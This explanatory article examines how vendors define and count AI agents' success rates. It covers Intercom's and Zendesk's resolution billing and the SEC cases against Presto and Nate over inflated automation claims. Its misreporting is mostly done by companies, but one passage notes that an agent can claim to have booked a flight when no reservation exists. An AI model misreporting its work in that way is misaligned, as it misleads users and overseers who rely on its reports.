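# Conflicts of interest in measuring how deployed AI agents perform

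## How an agent's success is counted, and who gains from the count

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a payment, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Businesses buy agents to answer enquiries, process paperwork and write code. The company that sells an agent usually also publishes its success rate, and some companies base their charges on that figure. The figure depends on a few decisions about how to count successes, and the people who make those decisions often stand to gain or lose money from the result.

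Definitions of an agent differ in the details. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required four properties. An agent had to make consequential decisions with little supervision, and pursue a broad goal by planning its own steps, which in practice meant making at least three "tool calls" (requests to other software) without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things outside the conversation and handle vague instructions across related tasks. Companies also use the word for narrower products, such as those that handle only customer support.

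The vendor is the company that sells the agent. The customer is the organisation that buys and uses it, such as an online shop. The end user is the person the agent serves, here the shopper. Support companies often call the shopper the customer too, so it helps to check whom a figure is about.

Before releasing an agent, a developer can test it on tasks the developer has written. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes giving the agent a task with fixed inputs and written success criteria, running several attempts because the results vary, and scoring each one. The tester knows the right answer and can start again from a clean copy of the database.

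In real use, nobody has written down the right answer. *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of tests drawn from companies' working agents, describes loosely written business requirements with unstated constraints, and success that depends on experts' subjective judgement. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, gathered similar complaints for NIST, the US standards agency, from workshops and published research: the true result of a case often comes late, is expensive to establish or never comes at all, and the field has no agreed metrics. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed a team whose agent handles insurance approvals for clinicians. The team got feedback late, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Buyers care most about the success figure from real use, but it is less well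 defined than a test score, which leaves room to choose how to count success.

### From one refund to a success rate

A shopper whose $40 kettle arrives broken asks the shop's support agent for a refund. To turn this request and thousands like it into a success rate, someone must first decide what counts as success, which requests to count, who keeps the records, who or what judges each case, and which results to publish.

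For an agent that handles refunds, success could mean that its last message promises a refund, that the support system shows the ticket as resolved, that the payment system shows $40 going out, or that the shopper has the money and never needs to write in again. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The guide's sample test for a refund agent therefore checks that the ticket is closed, the refund went through, the agent verified the shopper's identity, and the amount was 100 or less. A vendor that says it counts closed tickets is telling the truth, but it has chosen a definition that its agent meets more often than stricter ones.

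Lenient definitions of success need not come from self-interest. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) argues that evaluators of agents in general favour technical metrics that are easy to quantify and neglect how an agent fits into people's work or holds up over time. Closed tickets are easier to count than satisfied shoppers, so the most convenient measure also tends to be the one that serves commercial interests.

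The number of tries also matters. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three is about 98%. A vendor that counts a refund as handled when any of three tries works can therefore advertise a much higher success rate without improving the agent.

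The choice of denominator can change the success rate just as much. Suppose the shop's agent has 1,000 refund conversations in a month (these numbers are invented). In 450, the shopper gets the correct refund. In 200, the shopper stops responding after the agent replies, and nobody checks what happened. Another 250 go to human staff, 150 of them because the refund is above the agent's limit. In the last 100, the shopper leaves before explaining the problem.

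| Counting rule | Successes | Requests counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed refunds, all conversations | 450 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Leave out shoppers who left before explaining | 450 | 900 | 50% |
| Also count silent shoppers as successes | 650 | 900 | 72% |
| Also leave out sums above the agent's limit | 650 | 750 | 87% |

Each exclusion is defensible. An agent can hardly solve a problem that nobody explained, and it seems harsh to mark it down for obeying a limit that the shop set. But a manager who plans staffing around the 87% figure will schedule too few people, because a quarter of all conversations still go to human staff.

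The evidence for any row of that table is held in more than one place. Typically the vendor's system logs the conversation and the shop's payment system logs the refund. Similarly, Staufer and colleagues report that neither HubSpot nor the businesses that build agents with its Breeze product can fully see the other's part. Rao and colleagues list reasons why the parties do not pool their data. Logs may contain personal data that the holder cannot lawfully share without consent, companies have made privacy promises to their business customers, and much of the rest is proprietary. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, which leaves outsiders in a worse position still. A vendor can therefore honestly report a rate from its own log, where a shopper's silence looks like satisfaction, while the shop's telephone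 records show that the same shopper called the next day.

Code, people or a language model can then judge the cases. Code works for simple questions, such as whether a payment record exists. People can also do it, but they are slow and cost money. A model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge", is a language model that reads the conversation against written criteria and returns a verdict. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate such a judge against human experts and to let it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information. In 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build deployed agents. Of the 31 who described their methods, 74% relied on human checks and 52% used model judges, with some using both. All the interviewed teams that used model judges also sent doubtful cases to experts and had people check a sample of the confident verdicts.

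Whoever writes the judge's instructions can raise the success rate by asking whether the agent "addressed" the request, or by telling the judge to pass borderline cases. Model judges also have biases that don't come from their instructions. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research, rose from 42% to 95% with no change to the model. An Anthropic researcher had found that the grading rejected 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that some were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose after these problems were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it. The corrections look justified, but a developer has more reason to look for errors that lower its score than for errors that raise it.

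By this stage the vendor has many true percentages, one for each month, customer and type of request, and it can publish the best quarter from the customer with the best results. Contracts may prevent others from publishing competing figures. *IBIB* (2026), a comparison of eleven commercial AI systems, notes that several providers' agreements restrict benchmarking of their services. Its authors all work for Iterate.ai, which competes with some of the companies they ranked, and they disclose this prominently. Iterate.ai built the benchmark to check its own releases, but the paper contains no score for any Iterate.ai product.

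### Conflict of interest, fraud and error

None of these moves requires lying, so it would be wrong to call them fraud. The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, take it from the US Institute of Medicine, which defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as patients' health. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* stresses that a conflict exists whether or not anyone behaves badly. For a success rate, the primary interest is giving the people who rely on it an accurate figure. A vendor that compiles the figure and profits from it therefore has a conflict even if every number it publishes is right.

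Fraud involves deception, such as reporting refunds that never happened. Errors can occur without any motive, and a faulty counter may inflate the rate one month and deflate it the next. According to Bero and Grundy, a conflict of interest produces bias in a consistent direction. They cite studies in which funding from drug, tobacco, food and chemical companies biased results towards the sponsor's product, even after the researchers controlled for other biases in the methods. The funding could affect how the question is framed, how the study is conducted and how completely it is reported. These stages correspond closely to the choices behind the refund figure. A reader cannot tell from one flattering percentage whether it reflects fraud, error or a conflict of interest. A long run of discrepancies that all favour the vendor makes innocent error unlikely, though it does not establish fraud.

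A higher success rate wins the vendor contracts and supports its valuation. It also raises the next invoice if the customer pays per resolved conversation. That gives the customer a reason to check the rate, but the person who reads the dashboard may be the manager who chose the product. For that manager, reporting that it works half as well as promised would mean admitting to a bad purchase. *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* counts the desire for professional advancement among secondary interests, alongside money.

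An outside auditor wants to be hired again. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) pointed out that Scale AI, a data company that ranks language models, had OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it evaluated their models. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Scale AI skewed a ranking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control and refuse significant commercial ties to the developer and pay that depends on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator, and adds that evaluators can also have political or ideological conflicts. The shopper, who just wants the $40, can usually affect the count only by filling in a feedback form. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that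 people ignore such forms unless they are unhappy, which would bias the result against the vendor.

There is still a good case for letting vendors measure their own agents. A vendor can see conversations from many customers, so it can spot a failure that any one shop would meet only twice a year. It also knows what the agent can do and where its logs are misleading. Anthropic argues that the people closest to the product and its users are best placed to define success, and that even salespeople should contribute test cases. This is sensible advice for improving a product, but it is riskier as a way to produce a published success rate. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says that AI companies' evaluations of their own models are often sophisticated and commendably transparent, but argues that companies cannot credibly evaluate the products they build, just as they cannot audit their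 own accounts.

Vendors also lose customers if their figures mislead. A shop that bought an agent on a promise of 87% and finds its support staff as busy as ever will probably cancel. But this restrains vendors only if customers can tell they were misled. Among the builders in Pan and colleagues' survey, 39% compared their agent with a non-agent alternative such as existing software or staff, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. A shop that buys an agent may well know less than these builders.

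### What developers disclose: the 2025 AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index shows how much an outsider can learn from published material. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and kept 30 that met their definition of an agent, had some public or commercial importance (a developer worth at least $1 billion was enough) and were publicly available as general-purpose products at the end of 2025. Seven team members filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and papers, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The team ran no tests of its own. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 responded in substance.

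Eight of the fields concern safety, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the team found no public information for 135 of them. Information was missing most often for agents sold to businesses (66% of entries), compared with 44% for chat-based agents. The team found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Lead author Leon Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little about the safety of the agent built on it.

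Third-party testing was rarer still. The team found no information on it for 23 of the 30 agents and could document it only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. An outside firm ran penetration tests, or staged attacks, on HubSpot's Breeze, but HubSpot gives neither the method nor the results.

These findings concern safety disclosure and do not show that the agents work badly or that anyone inflates a success rate. A field may also be empty because a company did not publish its internal work. The Index contains less information about performance. Nine of the 30 agents had scores on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and none of the 45 fields records how often an agent succeeds in use. The Index also excludes agents built for a single domain, including the dedicated customer-service agents whose vendors count the successes they bill for.

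## Customer-service agents billed per resolution: Intercom and Zendesk

Intercom and Zendesk sell customer-service software. Both now offer AI agents that can finish a conversation without human help, and charge for each conversation the agent resolves. Each company also defines what counts as a resolution and runs the software that counts resolutions.

This arrangement is called outcome-based pricing. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* describes its common forms. A customer may pay for each success, buy successes in advance, pay a rate that varies with the agent's overall performance, or pay a fixed fee and get part of it back if the agent falls short. In each case, payment depends on how the contract defines success, and customers normally pay nothing for failed attempts. Most vendors still charge in other ways. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin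 Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 23% of companies in a 2026 survey of AI product builders used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

Business software more often costs a fixed amount per "seat", meaning per employee who uses it. Under that model, Intercom's revenue would shrink as its AI support agent, Fin, did more of the work. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, gives the example of a company with 1,000 support staff that might eventually need only 200. Intercom could have charged for every conversation instead, but potential buyers disliked paying for something that might not work while they still had to pay all their human staff, O'Reilly recalls in Chargebee's *How Intercom built its outcome based pricing model for AI*. Intercom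 therefore launched Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution.

Charging per resolution moves much of the risk to the vendor. Intercom's costs rise with every conversation Fin joins, whether or not Fin solves the problem. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 when it set the price at $0.99, so it began by losing money on each one. Intercom also offers a guarantee of up to $1 million if Fin misses its resolution targets, according to GTMnow, a business podcast. Intercom therefore has a strong reason to improve Fin's answers, whereas a vendor that charges per conversation gets paid even when the answers are useless.

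It has an equally strong reason to define success generously. Suppose Fin resolves 500 of a shop's conversations in a month, which brings Intercom $495. Another 50 resolutions would add $49.50, which Intercom could earn by improving Fin or, much more cheaply, by changing a rule so that 50 more of the existing conversations qualify. O'Reilly told Stripe that Intercom relied on "basic rules" to track whether a resolution was successful, and that she expected AI to check later whether people had got what they needed. The count also affects the value of the business, which Salesforce agreed to buy in June 2026 for $3.6 billion (Hale, 2026, *Salesforce snaps up customer service software giant Fin for $3.6bn*).

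### What Intercom charges for

In Intercom's rules, "customer" usually means the end user, such as the shopper with the broken kettle. As of late November 2026, Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. (Sales work has separate prices, up to $9.99 when Fin finds a promising buyer.) Fin must have given an actual answer, so Intercom doesn't charge for a reply to "hello". If the shopper then writes something like "Ok thanks", Intercom records a confirmed resolution, and if the shopper leaves without asking for more help, it records an assumed resolution at the same price.

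| How the conversation goes | Intercom's category | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper replies "That helped" | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Shopper leaves after an answer, satisfied or not | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Shopper later returns to the same conversation for more help | Resolution deducted | None |
| Shopper never replies to Fin's clarifying question | Abandoned | None |
| Shopper asks for a person | Escalation | None |
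| Staff member joins after Fin's answer, before the shopper asks for help | Resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin hands over because a step in a "Procedure" tells it to | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |
| Fin hands over because of a general rule the shop has set | Escalation | None |

Some of these rules favour the customer. The deduction applies even if the shopper comes back in a later billing period. If Fin asks "Which order do you mean?" and gets no reply, Intercom does not count the conversation as resolved, because Fin has not yet answered anything. Intercom also does not charge when Fin says it has no answer, or when Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

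If Fin does not detect the frustration and the shopper closes the window, Intercom charges for an assumed resolution. The company states this in its FAQ and suggests that customers set up rules to make Fin hand over sooner. The deduction covers only a return to the same conversation. Suppose Fin tells the shopper that the $40 will arrive within five days, but the money never comes and the shopper telephones the shop. Under the published wording, Fin's answer still counts as a resolution and Intercom keeps the $0.99. A participant on Intercom's forum raised this gap in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (August 2026).

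Intercom promises not to charge if the end user explicitly asks for a human at any point, but one exception is hard to reconcile with this promise. Intercom's customers can turn on a setting that makes Fin collect information before a handover. If the end user asks for help and then stops replying without giving that information, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

The test for phone calls is looser. According to Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes*, a call counts as a voice outcome when the caller asks a question, Fin gives at least one answer based on the Intercom customer's help content, and the call then ends. A call can therefore count even if the caller hangs up in annoyance.

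### The dispute over staff who step in

A long argument about assumed resolutions on Intercom's forum began in January 2025 with a post titled *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025). The member who posted it works for a company that makes photography equipment for museums, theme parks and event venues. When the equipment fails, visitors queue and the venue loses money, so staff who saw Fin giving a venue the wrong instructions took over at once. Because the venue had not yet asked for a person, Intercom recorded a resolution by Fin and charged for it. The equipment maker could have avoided the charge only by letting the venue try the wrong instructions first.

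A server outage made the problem worse. Several venues wrote in at once, and Fin had no access to information about the fault. Staff answered everyone immediately, and by bosbeest's account each reply cost about $1.

According to bosbeest, who partly accepts the reasoning, Intercom made the rule because a shop could otherwise avoid paying by telling its staff to type something after every correct answer from Fin, before the shopper had time to say thanks. Intercom's customers therefore have a conflict of interest too. Another forum member, Peter Moriarty, suggested as a compromise that Intercom cancel the charge whenever staff take over and investigate accounts where this happens unusually often. Card companies and insurers handle suspicious claims in roughly this way, and it would spare honest customers the charges caused by a rule meant to stop cheating.

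Intercom's support engineers first recommended better help articles and clearer instructions for Fin, then suggested banners and switching Fin off during outages. In May 2025 one of them, Paul Byrne, agreed that stepping in was good judgement and that Intercom should not penalise it. Other customers were less troubled. One had raised its rate of confirmed resolutions from 15% to almost 30% by letting Fin learn from past conversations. Another said Intercom had told them on a call that it does not charge if the same person contacts staff within 24 hours, even on a different ticket, which goes further than the published rule. A later reply in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* explains that the two sides kept misunderstanding each other because a message from the end user can cancel a resolution but one from staff cannot.

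At a company event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that a conversation would not count as a Fin resolution if a staff member replied after Fin. According to bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the announcement was on a huge slide beside the chief product officer. Six days later bosbeest thanked the company in a new thread and complained only that the statistics were still wrong. Intercom then corrected itself, saying it would still charge unless the end user had asked for more help. O'Reilly apologised for the mistake and said that Intercom was considering changes to how it measures resolutions. In June the company again told a reviewer, this time on the software review site TrustRadius (2025), that a conversation counts as resolved if the end user stays silent, even if staff follow up later.

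The new thread also contains a customer's own count. Over four weeks Fin took part in 40 conversations, and Intercom marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved. In reviewing those 16, bosbeest found that Fin had not solved the problem in nine. That leaves seven out of 40, or 17.5% (bosbeest wrote 12.5%, apparently a slip). At $0.99 each, the nine disputed resolutions come to $8.91, a trivial amount for a business, but Intercom's success rate was more than twice what the customer found. The sample is tiny, and the person judging it was already annoyed with Intercom and worked for a company whose staff often intervene, so the 17.5% should not be applied to other customers.

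Intercom has made its rules somewhat stricter since April 2025. Under that month's version, Intercom's *Fin resolutions*, the company counted a resolution even when the end user asked a follow-up question, if a staff member answered before Fin could. The current rules omit that clause and list follow-up questions among the ways an end user can ask for more help. A staff member who steps in before the end user writes again still does not cancel the charge.

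### From resolutions to outcomes

On 12 March 2026 Intercom changed its billing unit from the resolution to the "outcome". Its chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, explains why in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026). Customers had started to use Fin for subscription changes and disputed payments, where their own policies required a person to approve the last step. Fin gathered the facts and did most of the work, but Intercom earned nothing because a human finished the job. O'Reilly had made a similar point to Chargebee.

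Since then Intercom has charged $0.99 when Fin follows a Procedure, a set of steps that the business using Fin writes for one kind of case, and the Procedure ends in a handoff to a person. Intercom charges nothing if Fin hands over under a general rule that the business wrote for all its conversations. A shopper may be unable to tell the two handoffs apart, since a person takes over from Fin in both.

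The new charge is easy to defend, because a shop that wants a person to approve every large refund saves time if Fin has already checked the order and the shopper's identity. But Intercom now defines an outcome as Fin completing the action the business configured it to perform, which can happen while the shopper is still waiting for the money. This definition of "outcome" is looser than the one in Anthropic's testing guide.

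Customers now pay for some conversations that Fin hands off, but Intercom does not count handoffs as successes in Fin's resolution rate. Curran put that rate at an average of 67% across Intercom's customers in March 2026.

In June 2026 Intercom changed how it calculates Fin's resolution rate. It stopped counting Fin as "involved" in conversations where Fin had no opportunity to answer. Sher tells customers in *Update to Fin performance metrics* that their resolution rate will therefore rise, while the number of resolutions and the bill stay the same. Suppose a shop has 1,000 conversations, and Fin takes part in 800 and resolves 480, for a resolution rate of 60%. If Fin had no chance to answer in 50 of the 800, the new rate is 480 out of 750, or 64%. Intercom calls this a truer reflection of Fin's performance, which is fair for judging the quality of Fin's answers. The automation rate, the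 share of all conversations that Fin resolves, is more useful to a manager planning how many staff to employ. Intercom did not change that rate, which is 48% in this example.

### Zendesk's verified and contained resolutions

Zendesk also relies on customer inactivity, but it waits longer than Intercom and then checks the agent's response. Under the rules it introduced in August 2024, Zendesk generally counted an automated resolution in a chat after 72 hours without activity, provided that an AI evaluation found the response relevant. If the agent only recommended help articles, the end user also had to click on at least one. No click was needed if the agent wrote its own reply from the articles. Certain automatic email replies counted if nobody wrote back within 72 hours.

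At least on paper, the current rules give the model judge a harder task than checking relevance. After the same 72 hours, a language model reads the text of the conversation to confirm that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk charges only for conversations that pass this check, which it calls "verified resolutions". If a conversation fails but the end user never asked for more help, Zendesk calls it a "contained resolution".

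Zendesk's help pages refer customers to its sales staff for prices. *Zendesk Add-Ons*, its AWS Marketplace listing, gives a price of $1.50 per automated resolution, though customers can negotiate. Most plans also include an allowance of $2 to $10 a month for each human agent's seat, up to $5,000 a year. Zendesk is moving existing customers to the new pricing in stages, with 30 days' notice, so *Documentation resources for understanding automated resolution usage* has separate instructions for the old and new models.

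From 18 May 2026 Zendesk also changed its headline figure, the automated resolution rate. Zendesk (2026) sorts conversations into four groups to calculate it. In an unassisted conversation, the agent handled only small talk or sent system messages. In an assisted escalation, the agent contributed but a person finished the work. Contained and verified resolutions make up the rest. The old formula was:

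verified ÷ (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified) × 100

The new formula is:

(contained + verified) ÷ (unassisted + assisted escalations + contained + verified) × 100

Take a customer with 1,000 conversations in a month (the numbers are again invented).

| | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Assisted escalations | 300 | 300 |
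| Contained resolutions | 200 | 200 |
| Verified resolutions | 400 | 400 |
| Headline automated resolution rate | 40% | 60% |
| Resolutions that Zendesk charges for | 400 | 400 |

The rate rises by half although the agent has done the same work. At $1.50 per resolution, the bill is $600 under both formulas, before any allowance. But a manager who divides the $600 by the headline number of resolutions will get $1.00 per resolution instead of $1.50, so the product looks cheaper as well as better.

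The new rate is also less sensitive to bad answers. Suppose that next month the agent gets worse and the judge rejects 100 of the conversations it would previously have passed, while end users stay as quiet as before. With 300 verified and 300 contained resolutions, the old formula would show a fall from 40% to 30%, but the new one would still give 60%. The decline would appear in the breakdown and in the bill, which would drop to $450, but a customer who reads only the headline rate would miss it.

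A contained resolution is not necessarily a failure. The judge evaluates only the text, and a short conversation may not show whether the problem was solved. A shopper who receives a tracking link and leaves may be happy. Zendesk accurately describes contained resolutions as requests that the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. But until May 2026 the company counted these conversations against the agent in its headline rate. It now counts them as successes, although its own check could not confirm that they were.

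Zendesk published both formulas, warned customers that their rate might rise, and explained that the old categories no longer captured the work its agents did. In the same announcement that loosened the formula for its headline rate, it also stopped charging for the automatic replies it had counted as resolutions when nobody wrote back.

It also re-mapped up to two years of past conversations to the new definitions. Without this, charts would show a jump in May 2026 that had nothing to do with performance. But the dashboard no longer matches what customers saw at the time. A manager who told the board in February that the agent resolved 40% of conversations might now see 60% for the same month. The manager can still work out the old rate from the number of verified resolutions, but only if they know the formula has changed.

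On 19 May, the day after the change began, Zendesk said in a press release that a dedicated AI model "independently confirmed" every resolution it charged for. The checking model may well be separate from the agent that wrote the answers, and that separation is a safeguard against an agent grading itself. But Zendesk both runs the check and sends the invoice, so the check is not independent of the company. Zendesk tells customers who disagree with how it has categorized a ticket to contact its own customer support.

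### Is silence good enough?

People whose problem is solved often have no reason to write back. A shopper who asks when the shop opens, reads "nine o'clock" and leaves probably got what they wanted. Silence also takes no effort to record. If Intercom charged only for confirmed resolutions, it would not be paid for a lot of good work.

The size of the billing error depends on how many of the customers who leave without replying were helped. Suppose Fin answers 100 shoppers, of whom 40 say thanks and 60 leave without a word. If Fin helped 45 of the silent shoppers, a lenient rule that charges for everybody bills the shop for 15 failures, while a strict rule that charges only for confirmed resolutions leaves Intercom unpaid for 45 successes. If Fin helped only 20 of them, the lenient rule bills for 40 failures and the strict rule misses 20 successes. The two rules are equally wrong when Fin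 helped half of the silent shoppers, and the lenient rule is more accurate when it helped more than half. Neither company's rules include an estimate of that proportion, which must differ a great deal between a shop that mostly gets questions about opening hours and a firm that repairs cameras in theme parks.

A flawed count matters less to a customer that knows what proportion of its billed resolutions are real, because it can calculate what it pays for each real one. In the first case the shop pays $99 for 85 real resolutions, or $1.16 each, and can decide whether that is cheaper than paying staff to answer. On bosbeest's figures, 16 charges for seven real resolutions would come to $2.26 each. A customer that finds the price too high can ask for a discount or cancel. But neither dashboard shows this price, so a customer has to read a sample of conversations or consult its own records to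 work it out.

Zendesk's approach is better for billing because a language model also checks whether the request was "satisfactorily resolved", while Intercom relies only on the shopper's silence. Zendesk loses money whenever the model rejects a conversation in which the agent did help. Intercom's rule is easier for customers to apply because they can see for themselves whether the shopper wrote back, whereas a language model's opinion is harder to predict or dispute.

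Both companies also let customers open the conversations behind the bill, and Zendesk (2026) made this easier in May with a table that lists every ticket it counts. A customer who read the rules before signing up has little reason to say it was deceived when it pays for a conversation in which the shopper didn't reply.

But many customers learn the rules second-hand, and short summaries of Intercom's rules have been less accurate than its help pages. Stripe writes in the introduction to its interview that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue, which omits assumed resolutions. Curran wrote in March 2026 that the old pricing recognised value only when "a human was never involved", although Intercom had spent much of the previous year explaining to bosbeest why it charged when staff took over. The slide from May 2025 contained a similar error. All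 three make the charges sound narrower than they are. There is no sign that anyone meant to mislead. Intercom publicly corrected the slide only after a customer had thanked it for a change it had not made.

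## Presto Voice and Nate: automation rates that left out human workers

Presto Automation, an American restaurant technology company, sold a drive-through ordering agent called Presto Voice. The company told investors that the agent completed 95% or more of orders without intervention. The figure left out the workers Presto had hired in the Philippines and India, who entered the orders.

In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto over these and other statements. The settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), quotes internal messages alongside the public claims. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

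The automation rate here is the share of orders completed without human work. Presto Voice's rate could drop from 95% to zero depending on whose work is counted. This question hardly came up in the Intercom and Zendesk examples because everyone who took over from the agent worked for the customer.

### How Presto Voice took an order

Until 2022, Presto made most of its money from tablets that diners use to pay at the table. While preparing to join the stock market by merging with a listed shell company, it began to present itself as an AI business. It didn't have its own voice technology ready to sell, so it licensed a system from another company, Hi Auto. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology. These units were all in restaurants belonging to the fast-food chain Checkers, Presto's largest voice customer.

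In September 2022 Presto began installing units with its own technology for new customers. When a driver ordered, speech recognition software turned the words into text on a remote worker's screen. The worker entered the order in the ordering system, and software read a confirmation back to the driver. This version could not process an order without the worker.

Presto started testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants in June 2023. It could enter some orders itself, but workers entered about 70% of orders until at least December. Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing to the SEC, adds that people also supervised the remaining 30%, ready to correct mistakes.

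Using remote workers to take restaurant orders is a legitimate service. A worker thousands of miles away can free a restaurant employee to cook or serve just as software can, and Presto could have sold its product honestly as remote order-taking.

### Intervention by whom?

Between November 2021 and January 2023, Presto used the terms "automated order completion" rate and "non-intervention" rate interchangeably. In investor presentations, it reported rates of 95% to 99% for Checkers restaurants, and in the January 2023 presentation it said that Presto Voice had consistently achieved non-intervention rates above 95%. Both terms meant that *restaurant staff* had not intervened, but Presto left out that qualification, so investors could easily conclude that no one had intervened at all.

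Suppose a restaurant takes 1,000 orders and its staff have to step in on 50 of them. The figure of 50 is made up, but the share of orders entered by remote workers comes from the SEC's findings.

| What the rate counts | Original version | Pilot version |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that restaurant staff did not take over | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Orders that no remote worker had to enter | 0 (0%) | 300 (30%) |

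The non-intervention rate measured how well the software and the workers performed together. It is the same for both versions in the first row, although the pilot software does far more of the work. Presto could also have raised it by hiring better order-takers. In January 2022, one Presto executive told another that accuracy was not a major concern with humans involved, and could reach 95% or more.

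That is useful to a restaurant manager, who wants to know how often the drive-through will interrupt the kitchen. An investor also needs to know what it will cost Presto to grow. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Powered Drive-Thru Is Actually Run Almost Fully by Humans* (2023) reported that Presto aimed to triple its deployments to 1,200 locations in a year. If one remote worker can serve two restaurants at a time (another invented figure), expanding from 400 restaurants to 1,200 would raise the number of workers on duty from 200 to 600. Presto would need far fewer workers if its software really took 95% of the orders alone.

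Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto also wrote in five registration statements, which companies file when they offer shares, that Presto Voice eliminated human order-taking. No definition of automation would make this claim true. The SEC called it false, whereas it called the automation rates misleading.

In August 2023, according to Gizmodo, Presto was still saying that its system consistently took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". Four months later, it said "up to 95%" of orders "without any restaurant staff intervention". Presto had now specified whose intervention it was counting, but it had also changed 95% from a minimum to a maximum. Its December filing gives an average non-intervention rate of 85% for restaurants using its own technology, with 95% or more only at certain locations. At 85%, staff intervene in three times as many orders as at 95%. The average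 dates from almost a year after the investor presentation, so it does not prove that the earlier rates were wrong under Presto's own definition.

### An unchecked supplier and ignored warnings

When Presto Voice ran only on Hi Auto's technology, Hi Auto also supplied the automation rates. Presto reported them to investors without verifying them or disclosing their source. Its executives knew that human agents supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but the SEC found that the company had no detailed understanding of how much. An investor who read "95%" was relying on a supplier's assessment of its own product. The SEC did not find that Hi Auto's numbers were wrong.

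Several executives saw problems with Presto's terms. In October 2022 one told colleagues to stop using "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising the system, and a discussion followed about which term to use instead. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was telling investors about accuracy above 95% when "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". That same month, Presto filed its presentation with the 95% non-intervention claim.

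Nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its SEC filings. The company had no established process for drafting, reviewing or approving its regular reports, and the SEC treated this as a separate violation.

Presto began to correct the record only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and checked orders, and in November it said that they had to intervene in over 70% of orders. On 14 December it explained that the 70% figure applied to the few pilot restaurants, and that workers intervened in every order at most of the others. Gizmodo's report that Presto's AI needed help with 70% of orders had therefore understated the problem.

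The messages make an innocent mistake hard to believe, and the SEC found that Presto understood its terminology was likely to mislead. But it charged the company under a provision that requires only negligence, so it did not have to prove intent to deceive. Presto agreed to a cease-and-desist order, which forbids further violations of the same rules, and paid no civil penalty. The SEC (2025) attributes the lack of a penalty to Presto's cooperation and its efforts to put things right in its summary of the case, while the order also mentions the company's financial condition. Quartz had reported in early 2024 that Presto was running out of money and losing some of its biggest clients, and Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares that August.

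### Nate's shopping app

The government alleges deliberate fraud at Nate, a New York start-up. Albert Saniger founded the company in 2018 to build an app that would buy things from any online shop. A user buying trainers would tap "buy", and Nate would choose the size, fill in the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. Saniger told investors that AI carried out these steps.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him separately. He has pleaded not guilty, and everything in this account of his conduct is an allegation. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Nate's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" while it claimed to automate purchases. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call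 centre completed the orders by hand.

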